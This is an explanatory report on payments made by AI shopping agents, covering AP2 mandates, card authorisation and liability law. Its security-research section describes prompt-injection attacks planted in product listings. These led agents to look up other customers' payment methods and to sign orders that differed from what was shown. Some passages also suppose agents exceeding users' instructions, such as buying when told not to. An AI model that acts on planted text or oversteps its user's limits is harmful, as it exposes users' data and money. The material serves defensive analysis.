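An unconditional right would instead give the vendor too little reason to invest in safety, because the vendor does not bear all the harm its agent might cause, such as overloading the website or exposing other customers' data. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation. A website could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met verifiable standards for authorisation, security, audit records, request rates and use of data. It could still refuse agents that did not meet those standards. The right would not cover agents that bypass security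 systems or ignore a user's decision to revoke access.

The paper explains well why neither side should have an absolute veto, but it does not show that certification would work in practice. Its simulations use chosen values and are not estimates of any real dispute. The preferred rule also shifts toward delegation when the user and vendor create most of the value, and toward control by the website when the main concern is privacy or harm to third parties.

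### What a website can still do

Without relying on the CFAA, a shop that objects to agents can sue for breach of its terms of service, close the customer's account, or use technical measures to block the agent. It may also have copyright or misappropriation claims if an agent takes protected material.

A shop's contract claims are most straightforward against its customers, who accepted its terms. An agent's vendor may not have agreed to them. The shop can close customers' accounts quickly, but it then loses paying customers. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

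Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, on September 20, 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, Constantin reports. Meta had said that Muse cannot see passwords and uses them only through secure storage. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

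A block works only if the shop can recognise the agent. If the vendor disguises its agent to get past the block, the shop can try a contract claim. Whether the disguise also breaks hacking law is unsettled, because the Ninth Circuit did not decide the question of authorisation.

Shops can also allow agents on agreed terms. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, now offers a service that lets agents find products and check out through its systems.

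### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Many agents do not run in a browser on the user's machine. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If the company's purchasing agent works this way, the agent vendor's computer contacts the shop directly, and the fact the Ninth Circuit relied on is missing. The manager might type the same request and receive the same printer either way.

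A provider would weaken its position further by making purchases through its own accounts, because it could not then rely on a customer's right to use the customer's own account. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed.

The table shows how the ruling applies to three ways of ordering the printer after the shop has told the vendor to stay off its website. The last two rows are inferences, because the court has not decided such cases.

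| Arrangement | Who probably accesses the shop's computers | Vendor's position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Browser on the company's machine, company's account | The company | Strong, if the facts match those in *Amazon v. Perplexity* |
| Vendor's virtual computer, company's account | Unsettled, but the vendor is a plausible answer | Uncertain, because *Power Ventures* may require the shop's permission as well as the company's |
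| Vendor's computer, vendor's account | The vendor | Weak, because the vendor has no customer's account rights to inherit |

Wu's rule would treat the first two arrangements alike, as long as the agent was carrying out the company's task, but no court has adopted it. Until one does, a vendor that moves its agent from the customer's computer to its own servers may need the shop's permission for purchases that previously needed only the customer's permission.

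## How is a payment made by an agent approved?

When the agent pays with an ordinary card at the shop's checkout, the shop sends the card details and the amount through its payment processor and a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment within seconds. Bankers call this decision an authorisation.

### What a card issuer checks

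The issuer checks that the card is valid, that nobody has reported it stolen, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the payment doesn't look like fraud. It may also compare the security code and billing address with its records, or ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in a banking app. An approval normally reserves the amount, and the money moves later, when the shop submits the charge for settlement.

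The shop's request identifies the shop and its line of business but usually does not list the goods. For some company cards, shops also send details of each item, but generally after the issuer has approved the payment. In the printer example, the issuer receives a request for $280 from an office supplier. It has no record of the manager's instruction, so it could not distinguish the correct order from a $280 order for the wrong printer.

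The shop then charges the stored card $15 a month for ink, and each charge is a separate request. The issuer approves one payment of $280 and twelve of $15, but is never asked to approve the total of $460.

### Card tokens and codes for a single payment

A company can limit an agent's use of its card in advance with a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only under set conditions, such as at one shop, up to a certain amount or until a certain date. A thief can do less with the token than with the card itself. Visa and Mastercard both use tokens in their services for agents, according to PPC Land (2026), and Visa's design keeps the real card number from the agent.

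Whether a token stops the ink charges depends on how its limit works. If the limit is $300 per payment, every charge goes through. If it is $300 in total, the token covers the printer and one month of ink ($280 + $15 = $295), and the issuer declines the second ink charge, which would bring the total to $310. A token that works only once stops all the ink charges. But a declined charge does not cancel the subscription, so the shop could still claim that the company owes the rest.

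An EU regulation from 2018 ties the customer's approval to a particular payment. People who pay online generally have to identify themselves with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint. They must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee. This requirement is called dynamic linking.

Dynamic linking would prevent a shop or a compromised agent from turning an approved payment of $280 into one of $460, or from sending the money to someone else. It would not reveal the subscription, because the code does not cover the goods. Later payments of the same amount to the same payee can be exempt, so the manager would not normally have to approve each month's ink. The rule is also hard to apply to an agent that shops alone, because the final price, and perhaps the choice of shop, is still unknown when the manager gives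 the instruction.

### The five roles in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records of what the user agreed to. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

- *Shopping agent.* It finds the product, builds the order and carries out the purchase.
- *Merchant.* It supplies the order details, is responsible for their accuracy, and checks that the agent may buy these items.
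- *Credential provider.* This is often a digital wallet. It releases a payment credential after checking that the agent may use it.
- *Merchant payment processor.* It handles the payment after checking that the credential is meant for this order.
- *Trusted surface.* This is a screen that shows the user what the agent proposes, obtains consent and creates the signed record.

The shopping agent will normally use a language model, and the merchant, credential provider and processor may use one too. The trusted surface must not use one, and every validation step must run in deterministic code, whichever role performs it. These rules follow from the threat model in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, which assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

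One company may play several roles, or even all five. For example, the trusted surface can be a non-AI part of the shopping agent's own app, according to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*. A buyer should therefore find out who runs each check.

A card payment made using AP2 still needs the issuer's authorisation. In the purchase described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the issuer approves or declines the payment near the end. It may receive a signal that an AI agent took part, and it may ask the user to confirm.

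### Checkout and Payment Mandates

AP2 uses two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. Because the two are separate, the payment companies do not automatically receive the list of items.

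Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, such as a maximum price, while a closed mandate covers one particular order. If the manager is present at the checkout, they approve the closed mandates directly. If the manager is away, the agent signs the closed mandates itself, relying on open mandates that the manager approved earlier.

Digests connect these records. The merchant signs a description of the final order, and software computes a digest of it. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* calls this value `checkout_hash`, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* calls the same value `transaction_id`:

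checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(order signed by the merchant)

H is a hash function, normally SHA-256. If somebody attaches the Payment Mandate to a different order, the values no longer match.

An open mandate also includes the agent's public key. The agent has to sign the closed mandate with the matching private key, so a thief who copies the open mandate cannot use it without that private key. The closed mandate contains a digest of the open one, which prevents anyone from substituting an open mandate with looser conditions.

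A purchase with the manager away works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the manager, who approves them.
2. The agent assembles an order, and the shop signs it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own key.
4. The credential provider checks the open and closed Payment Mandates and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets every condition in the open Checkout Mandate.
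6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and handles the payment.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, each with a digest of the closed mandate it accepted.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires whoever checks a mandate to verify the signatures, confirm that the closed mandate keeps any values already fixed in the open one, and then test each condition. A condition that the checking software does not recognise counts as failed. If a check fails, the receipt contains an error code.

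The value of the manager's signature depends on who holds the key. In one arrangement, an outside issuer gives the manager a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign. In the other, the agent's vendor signs with its own key after its trusted surface has obtained the manager's consent. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the shop has to trust the vendor's statement that the manager agreed.

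### The printer order under an open mandate

The manager's instruction might become these two open mandates, shown here in simplified form:

```
Open Checkout Mandate
  allowed merchants:  the shop
  line items:         one of PRN-280 or PRN-295
  agent key:          purchasing agent
  expires:            Friday, 17:00

Open Payment Mandate
  amount range:       up to 30000 (US cents)
  allowed payees:     the shop
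  execution date:     no later than Friday
  reference:          digest of the mandate above
  agent key:          purchasing agent
  expires:            Friday, 17:00
```

The manager cannot just write "a printer", because the line-items condition uses product identifiers. The agent has to propose acceptable models before the manager leaves. Conditions are optional, so if the manager approves a mandate without a line-items condition, no verifier checks which products the agent buys. The units also need care, because AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 in one of its examples.

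On Thursday the agent orders the $280 printer. The amount, 28,000 cents, is allowed, the shop is on the list and the date is early enough, so the credential provider releases the token. The later ink charges do not affect the approval because they are not part of this payment.

The result for the Checkout Mandate depends on how the shop lists the ink, because the line-items rule compares product identifiers and quantities and allows no extra items.

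| How the shop lists the ink | Does the order meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| As a separate item next to the printer | No |
| In a bundle with its own identifier, PRN-280-INK | Only if the manager's list includes the bundle |
| As a term of sale attached to PRN-280 | Yes |

In the third case every check passes, and the company has an order that will cost $460. In the other two, the shop is responsible for refusing its own sale, because it checks the Checkout Mandate and the credential provider checks only the payment side. A shop with faulty or dishonest software could complete the order anyway, although the saved mandate would later be evidence against it.

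AP2 has no ready-made condition that forbids subscriptions. Version 0.2 defines two conditions for Checkout Mandates and eight for Payment Mandates, and none of them covers the terms of sale. A budget condition can limit total spending if the agent uses one mandate repeatedly, but it is not designed for monthly charges that a shop makes to a stored card.

The company could define its own condition, since AP2 allows extensions with a name, a data format and a method of evaluation. A shop that did not recognise the condition would have to reject the mandate, and the agent could then ask the manager to approve the order directly. That would be safe, but the manager would have to return to give approval, and somebody would have to think of subscriptions in advance.

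When the manager is present from the start, the trusted surface shows the final order, but the screen may omit the ink. In one AP2 example, the agent's request carries the text for the confirmation screen, a table of names, quantities and prices, separately from the mandates. For the printer, that table might contain one line for $280. A trusted surface should therefore compare the display text with the order the merchant signed.

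### Using one mandate for two purchases

Separate orders can each fall within a mandate's price limit but together exceed it, as they can with a permission check that keeps no record of earlier orders. If the mandates allow two shops, the agent could order a $280 printer from one and a $290 printer from the other, spending $570 in all.

AP2 prohibits this, but the prohibition applies to the shopping agent, which must not present an open mandate again unless it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. AP2 assigns this duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model, even though the same document treats language models as potential attackers. This may be a drafting error. AP2 elsewhere suggests a safer arrangement, where ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key.

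The verifiers can enforce the rule only for the mandates they receive. The first shop has no record of the order at the second. A credential provider that handles both payments can recognise the shared open mandate, because both closed mandates contain its digest, and can refuse the second payment. AP2 permits credential providers, card networks and processors to do this but does not require it. If the agent pays with cards from two providers, neither provider can detect on its own that the payments share an open mandate.

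The company can reduce this risk by restricting the mandate to one card and choosing a provider that tracks used mandates. A short expiry also helps because it leaves less time for a second order. The budget condition is stricter than the general rule because whoever evaluates it must keep a running total.

If the first shop's system crashes before it sends a receipt, the agent must not try the second shop, even if the first order failed. This prevents the company from buying two printers, but it may mean the company has no printer by Friday.

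### What AP2's records can prove in a dispute

If the company disputes the order, a reviewer verifies the Checkout Mandate as the merchant should have and recomputes the digest of the signed order. The reviewer then checks the Payment Mandate against that digest and confirms that each receipt matches its closed mandate. According to AP2, records that pass these checks can serve as evidence of what the user and each role saw.

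Given this evidence, the shop could not plausibly claim that the agent had accepted a different price, and the company could not deny that the agent's key had signed the order. The company might still argue that an intruder had stolen the key, because a valid signature shows only that someone used it.

If the signed order lists the $15 monthly charge for ink, the shop can prove that the agent accepted it. The company can prove that the manager approved only a list of printers and a $300 limit. If the order does not mention the charge, the shop needs other evidence, such as its product page.

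The mandates do not contain that page, the manager's conversation with the agent, or the reasons for the agent's choice. They cannot show that the manager understood the screen or had the company's permission to spend $300. A receipt confirms that the shop accepted the order, but not that the printer arrived.

The evidence may also be hard to collect. The agent and the merchant may each have the Checkout Mandate, while the credential provider, the network and the processor may have the Payment Mandate. A bank examining the payment may therefore have to get the order details from the merchant or the agent's vendor. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep the records, and it leaves automatic retrieval to later versions. Its stated aim is to give payment networks evidence for applying their own liability rules, which still determine who pays.

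### What security researchers found

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rates 8 of them as high-risk in at least one of five ways to deploy it. Its main conclusion is that valid signatures do not ensure that an order reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can, before anyone signs, manipulate the information an agent uses.

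The count of eight depends on fine judgements. Each score is the average of a standard severity rating and a rating of agent-specific factors, multiplied by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use. For manipulation of the agent's information before signing, the calculation is:

(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

A threat is high-risk if it scores 7.0 or higher. Lowering one of the ten agent-specific factors by half a point, the smallest possible change, would reduce the score to 6.9 and make the threat medium-risk.

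One of the demonstrations closely resembles the printer order. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller claims in its material that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and the component that should have warned the user accepts this explanation. The user then approves an open mandate for up to $80 that does not restrict who receives the money. The shop later charges $80, and every signature is valid. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface use ordinary code to reject any mandate whose maximum exceeds the user's original limit.

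No complete public deployment of AP2 existed at the time, so the researchers built their own test system. Their demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work against a real service.

In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested AP2's sample software for purchases with the user present. They placed misleading text in product listings, recorded what the agent did, and measured success rates.

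| What the text caused | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up another customer's payment methods | 90% |
| The signed order differed from the products or prices displayed | 56% |
| The agent chose a more expensive product because of a factual claim | 73.3% |

These figures come from the small, inexpensive Google models that the sample agents use by default, except those in the third row, which come from a direct successor. The researchers had also refined the wording of the attacks by testing them on an unprotected system. Results varied widely between models. The attack using the factual claim succeeded in 23.3% of cases on the older default model, but in only 1.2% on one model from another company. It had some success on all 17 Google models tested, so a better model reduces the problem but is not guaranteed to remove it.

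The third attack is the most relevant to the ink example. It contains no command that the model could recognise as suspicious, and the resulting order matches the shop's listing. A claim that the cheaper printer was out of stock could work like this. A $300 limit would still cap the payment, and AP2's designers intend such conditions to restrict what a misled agent can do. But the sample agent left the list of conditions empty, and the software finds no violation in an empty list.

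In this mode, AP2 relies mainly on the user to review the final order. The success rates measure the agent's actions, so they do not show how many users would have noticed a problem on the confirmation screen.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence that prevents the agent from choosing whose payment methods to look up and compares the order with a saved copy of the listing. In their tests, it stopped the first two attacks without blocking legitimate orders. It can't reliably identify the third, so it asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the user has set no budget.

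Two studies examined earlier versions of AP2. A team including Sen Gupta (2026) showed that planted text could change product rankings and expose another user's data. Louck and colleagues note that this test covered only one shopping task with ten trials. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payments* (2026) addressed attacks that reuse mandates or apply them in the wrong context. Version 0.2 of AP2 added protections against such reuse.

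### Other protocols and the FIDO Alliance's work

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to provide portable proof of what a user approved. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the industry standards body FIDO Alliance, describes AP2 as the system for recording and sharing permissions, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence for them. Verifiable Intent can be used with AP2 or on its own, and each party receives only the details it needs.

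Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as a record for use after a purchase. Kaushik expects that issuers could also check it when they authorise a payment. An issuer that did so could compare the printer payment with the manager's signed limit, which an ordinary card request does not contain. The issuer could object to the ink only if the record also contained a signed condition about subscriptions.

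Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops distinguish recognised shopping agents from unwanted bots. The agent signs its web requests with a key, and the shop can verify the signature. In the printer example, the signature would identify the agent but would not establish what the manager had told it to buy.

OpenAI and Stripe launched their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. It covers the checkout and can give the shop a payment token limited to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. A $300 token would allow the $280 payment, but it contains no rule about the ink.

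The FIDO Alliance, best known for passkeys as a replacement for passwords, now hosts the work on common standards. Google donated AP2 to it in April 2026, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent. According to PPC Land, one working group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will cover how an agent proves that it acts for an authenticated user. Another, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will write specifications for payments. The Alliance did not announce a date for the first drafts.

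Some details of AP2 need correction before then. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for a related shopping protocol, points out that AP2 version 0.2 gives two inconsistent rules for how a merchant signs an order. One rule requires a signature method with built-in randomness, while the other accepts any method if the order itself contains enough unpredictable data. Two developers could therefore both follow the text and build systems that reject each other's orders.

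## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment was not what the user wanted?

AP2's records can show what a user signed, but payment law and the card networks' rules still determine who bears the loss. That depends partly on what went wrong. A thief may take over the agent and order a printer for another address. The agent may exceed its instructions, as it did with the ink if the manager's $300 limit covered the total cost. Or it may follow its instructions but choose badly, as it did if the limit covered only the printer.

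*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, separates a user's disputes with a bank from disputes with the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers the law on bank disputes largely settled, mostly against users who hand over their login details, and the law on disputes with the agent's provider open. American law also treats consumers and companies differently, so it is easier to start with a person buying the printer for home use.

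### Bank accounts and debit cards in the United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule with official comments. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
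- The consumer received no benefit from it.

The main exception covers anyone to whom the consumer has given an "access device", which means a card, code or other way into the account. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under an official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker given such a device goes beyond the authority they were given. If someone lends a housemate a debit card to buy a $280 printer and the housemate also buys $180 of ink, the cardholder can't recover the $180 from the bank as an unauthorised payment.

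The exception does not cover people who obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. In its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the CFPB gives the example of a consumer who shares account details with a merchant or lender, and a fraudster then hacks that company and uses the details to make transfers. Those transfers are unauthorised. The same reasoning should apply if a hacker steals logins from an agent's provider. The bank cannot make the consumer bear more of the loss by arguing that giving an agent a password was careless, because negligence does not increase a consumer's liability under the regulation.

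How much a victim of theft can lose depends on when the victim reports it, according to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

| When the consumer reports the problem | Limit on the consumer's loss |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card or code was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After those two days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit for transfers after the 60 days |

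The consumer pays for the later transfers in the last two rows only if the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented them. Suppose a consumer learns on Monday that someone has stolen the login. The thief orders a $280 printer on Tuesday and another on Friday, and the consumer reports the theft the following Monday. The consumer is liable for $50 for the first two days plus $280 for Friday's order, or $330.

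The 60-day rule matters for subscriptions because small monthly charges are easy to overlook. Suppose a thief signs up for the ink, the shop charges $15 in the middle of each month from January, and the bank sends a statement at the end of each month. The 60 days after the January statement end around April 1. A consumer who reports nothing all year could have to pay the nine charges from April to December, totaling $135, plus any amount due under the first two rows.

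A payment is harder to classify when an attacker tricks the agent into making it with text planted on a web page. The attacker never obtains the login, because the agent uses it on the attacker's behalf. The comment on fraud covers a person who "obtained the access device", so a bank could argue that the comment doesn't apply and that the consumer had furnished access to the agent.

### Credit cards in the United States

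Regulation Z has a similar definition for credit cards. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, unauthorised use is use that does not benefit the cardholder, by another person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority". State law usually determines whether such authority exists. As with Regulation E, a cardholder who lends a card to someone who then overspends is liable until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

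A cardholder can lose at most $50 to unauthorised use. If a thief orders online with only the details printed on the card, the cardholder owes nothing, because the issuer has provided no way to identify the person using the card. The major card networks also voluntarily promise that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions.

Regulation Z's comment on fraud is broader than Regulation E's. It covers a person who obtained the card by fraud "or otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. A seller who plants a false instruction to make an agent buy ink has arguably initiated the transaction through fraud, even without holding the card. On this reading, a consumer whose agent followed such an instruction would be better off having paid by credit card.

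### Can software be a "person"?

Both definitions require that a "person" other than the customer made the payment. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, such as a corporation or partnership, and Regulation Z's definition is nearly the same (copy on CustomsMobile). Neither definition includes software, so the agent does not qualify, which leaves two candidates for who made the payment.

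The company that provides the agent is legally a person, so it may have initiated the transfer if it runs the agent on its own servers with the consumer's login. But the consumer furnished the company with that login, so the exception applies and the payment still doesn't count as unauthorised.

The other is the consumer, on the view that the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held about access to Amazon's website. On that view, the consumer made the payment, so it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. This reading is more likely for an agent that runs on the consumer's own computer.

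The consumer probably bears the loss from an agent's mistake, whether the payment counts as made by the provider or by the consumer using a tool. The exception for furnished access covers a payment by the provider, because the consumer gave the provider the login. Arguing that the login went to software and not to a person would not help the consumer, because a payment that no other person made is not an unauthorised transfer. The choice between the two readings matters more for revocation. If the provider made the payments, the consumer can tell the bank that the provider has lost its authority, and later payments by the provider become unauthorised. If the consumer made them with a tool, the regulation gives such a notice no clear effect, and changing the password is safer.

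Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about how clear the law is. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E provides no clear framework for disputes about agents. Goodwin's view seems more persuasive when an agent only exceeds its instructions, because the comment about family members and co-workers supports the same result. The Center's criticism is stronger for attacks that use planted text.

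### When the agent followed its instructions but chose badly

Payment law gives the user less help when the agent had permission to buy and the shop delivered what it sold. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. The passenger could argue that the flight also had to be usable, even though the instructions didn't say so.

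Federal law lets a consumer who paid by credit card dispute a charge for goods that the consumer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the consumer and normally recovers the money from the merchant through a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. Goodwin notes that the merchant therefore bears the loss in practice, and that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor.

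This can be unfair to a shop that did exactly what the agent asked. Goodwin expects some buyers to present ordinary regret as a problem with delivery. If the ink arrives every month as the order described, a buyer will have difficulty arguing that the shop failed to deliver as agreed.

Consumers who have a claim against the shop, for example because its checkout page was misleading, can also raise it with the card issuer. They must first try to settle it with the shop, and can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase. With some exceptions, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of home. State law determines where an online order takes place. A single $15 ink charge is too small, so the consumer would have to show that the printer and the ink were one purchase.

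Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent protection. Its list of errors includes unauthorised transfers, incorrect transfers and bookkeeping mistakes, but not disappointing goods. A debit card user who is unhappy with a purchase has to rely on the card network's voluntary rules or the shop's returns policy.

### Payments from a company's account

The company in the printer example has fewer protections than a consumer. Regulation E applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover the company's bank account.

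Under state law, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers a company's payment orders to its bank. The bank and the company may agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code and a second approval. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives its agent everything the procedure requires therefore takes on much of the risk of theft as well as the risk of mistakes.

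Company credit cards are an exception, because Regulation Z's $50 limit applies to organisations too. But an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree on different terms with the company. The right to complain to the issuer about a shop covers only consumer credit. If the agent bought the ink on a company card, the company would probably have to pay the issuer, because it gave the agent the card and the agent at most exceeded its authority.

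### Consent and proof in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form that the payer and the bank agreed in advance. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the card or banking app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

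The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 after a loss or theft, or the whole amount in cases of fraud or gross negligence. The record of use does not necessarily prove gross negligence.

The directive has no counterpart to the American exception for furnished access. If a European consumer's agent exceeds its instructions, the bank may need more evidence than a correct login. The consumer could use the instruction to show that they consented only to buying a printer. The bank could reply that the consumer gave the agent the means to consent in the agreed form, and that sharing security codes broke the duty to keep them safe. The directive does not clearly resolve this, but it gives the consumer a better starting position than Regulation E does. A company may have less protection, because businesses can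 agree with their banks to drop the rules on proof and on the €50 limit.

The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35 in place of €50.

The EU plans to replace the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. One change would require payment providers to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as the provider. This change would not help a buyer whose agent misread an offer. The directive's rules apply until the new regulation takes effect.

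### How American banks responded in 2026

Banks designed their fraud controls on the assumption that a person is using the account. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two speakers at an industry conference in June warned that banks had not designed these controls for software acting as the customer.

In October, Citi said it does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents too. Bank of America limited agents' access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Liability may not be the only motive, since Albu also reports that banks told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products with higher returns, in which case banks would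 lose a cheap source of funds.

Several banks then changed their terms. Citi's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, as 송 reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). PNC and Citizens made similar changes, as did Wells Fargo, whose new terms took effect on November 24.

Bank terms that put AI agent losses on customers add little to Regulation E when an agent exceeds its instructions. When an agent is hacked, the terms appear to go further than the law permits, because the hacker's transfers are still unauthorised and federal law forbids agreements that waive the consumer's protection against them. In December, California began examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*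 (2026).

### Would better records settle these disputes?

The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed this problem at its annual conference in November. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds the user's instructions.

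More records might not be enough to resolve a dispute over an agent's payment. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three can be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. On this argument, AP2 documents the disagreement but does not resolve it.

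Luitel's example is strongest where the instruction never leaves the agent's provider, because the retailer accepts a login that the user approved weeks earlier and cannot know about today's restriction. Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that the user approves before the agent starts and that other companies can check. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would require certain agents to keep real-time records and would direct a federal agency to identify or develop standards for proving delegation. It would not expressly require records that trace the whole transaction from the user's request to the result.

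Supporters of signed mandates can answer that mandates are meant to address this problem. A white paper by an industry coalition and Meta, introduced in FS Vector's *Agentic Payments*, proposes that mandates and restricted payment credentials define an agent's authority, and that the industry agree on a framework before regulators impose fragmented or rigid rules. If the shirt buyer had signed a mandate that allowed no purchases, and the shop and payment provider had to check it, the order would have failed. If one of them had skipped the check, the record would show which one.

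This works well for written limits, but it doesn't help much with the ink, because the manager never addressed subscriptions. Goodwin predicts that disputes will concentrate on details that neither the user nor the provider mentioned, since nobody can list every contingency. Wagman similarly calls signed mandates necessary but insufficient, because a signature cannot prove that the agent acted in the user's interest.

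Wagman would decide in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips. Whichever party had not adopted them had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade.

Under that test, the bank probably should not bear the loss for the ink, because it saw only small, ordinary charges. The shop could have stated the total in machine-readable form, and the agent's provider could have programmed the agent to add up recurring costs. The manager could have written "including any subscriptions", but only if they had thought of subscriptions. A rule might therefore make the shop bear the loss if it hid the total, and the provider bear it if its agent ignored a total that the shop displayed. The objection is that users would have less reason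 to give clear instructions, and that providers would pass the cost on in their prices.

Card networks have partly addressed this question. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. According to Goodwin, following these rules will probably protect a provider from the network's fines, but customers can still sue.

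### Who pays the $180?

The table applies these rules to the ink charges. It shows whether the buyer or the payment system would probably bear the loss, before any claim against the shop or the agent's provider.

| How the buyer pays | If a thief ordered the ink | If the agent ordered it by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer, debit card | Mostly the bank, if the consumer reports it in time | The consumer |
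| US consumer, credit card | Mostly the issuer or the shop | The consumer, unless a dispute about the goods succeeds |
| US company, credit card | Mostly the issuer or the shop, unless the company agreed to other terms | The company |
| US company, bank transfer | The company, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | The company |
| EU consumer, card or bank account | Mostly the bank, unless the consumer was grossly negligent | Unsettled, and the bank has to prove consent |

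In the American rows, whether the $300 limit covered the ink makes little difference to the bank. A buyer who keeps the ink has also received a benefit, so they cannot claim unauthorised use.

Telling the bank that the agent may no longer make payments does not end the subscription, because the shop makes the monthly charges itself. An American consumer who pays by debit card can order the bank to stop a recurring payment by giving notice at least three business days ahead. The company has to cancel with the shop, and cancelling early could save most of the $180 if the terms allow it.

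The meaning of the limit matters if the company seeks the money from the agent's provider. Goodwin expects the outcome to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. If the provider's setup screen asked for a maximum total cost and the manager entered $300, the company has good evidence that the agent overspent by $160. If the screen asked only for a maximum price, the provider can reply that a $280 printer matched the manager's order.

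## Can one layer replace another, or must they be combined?

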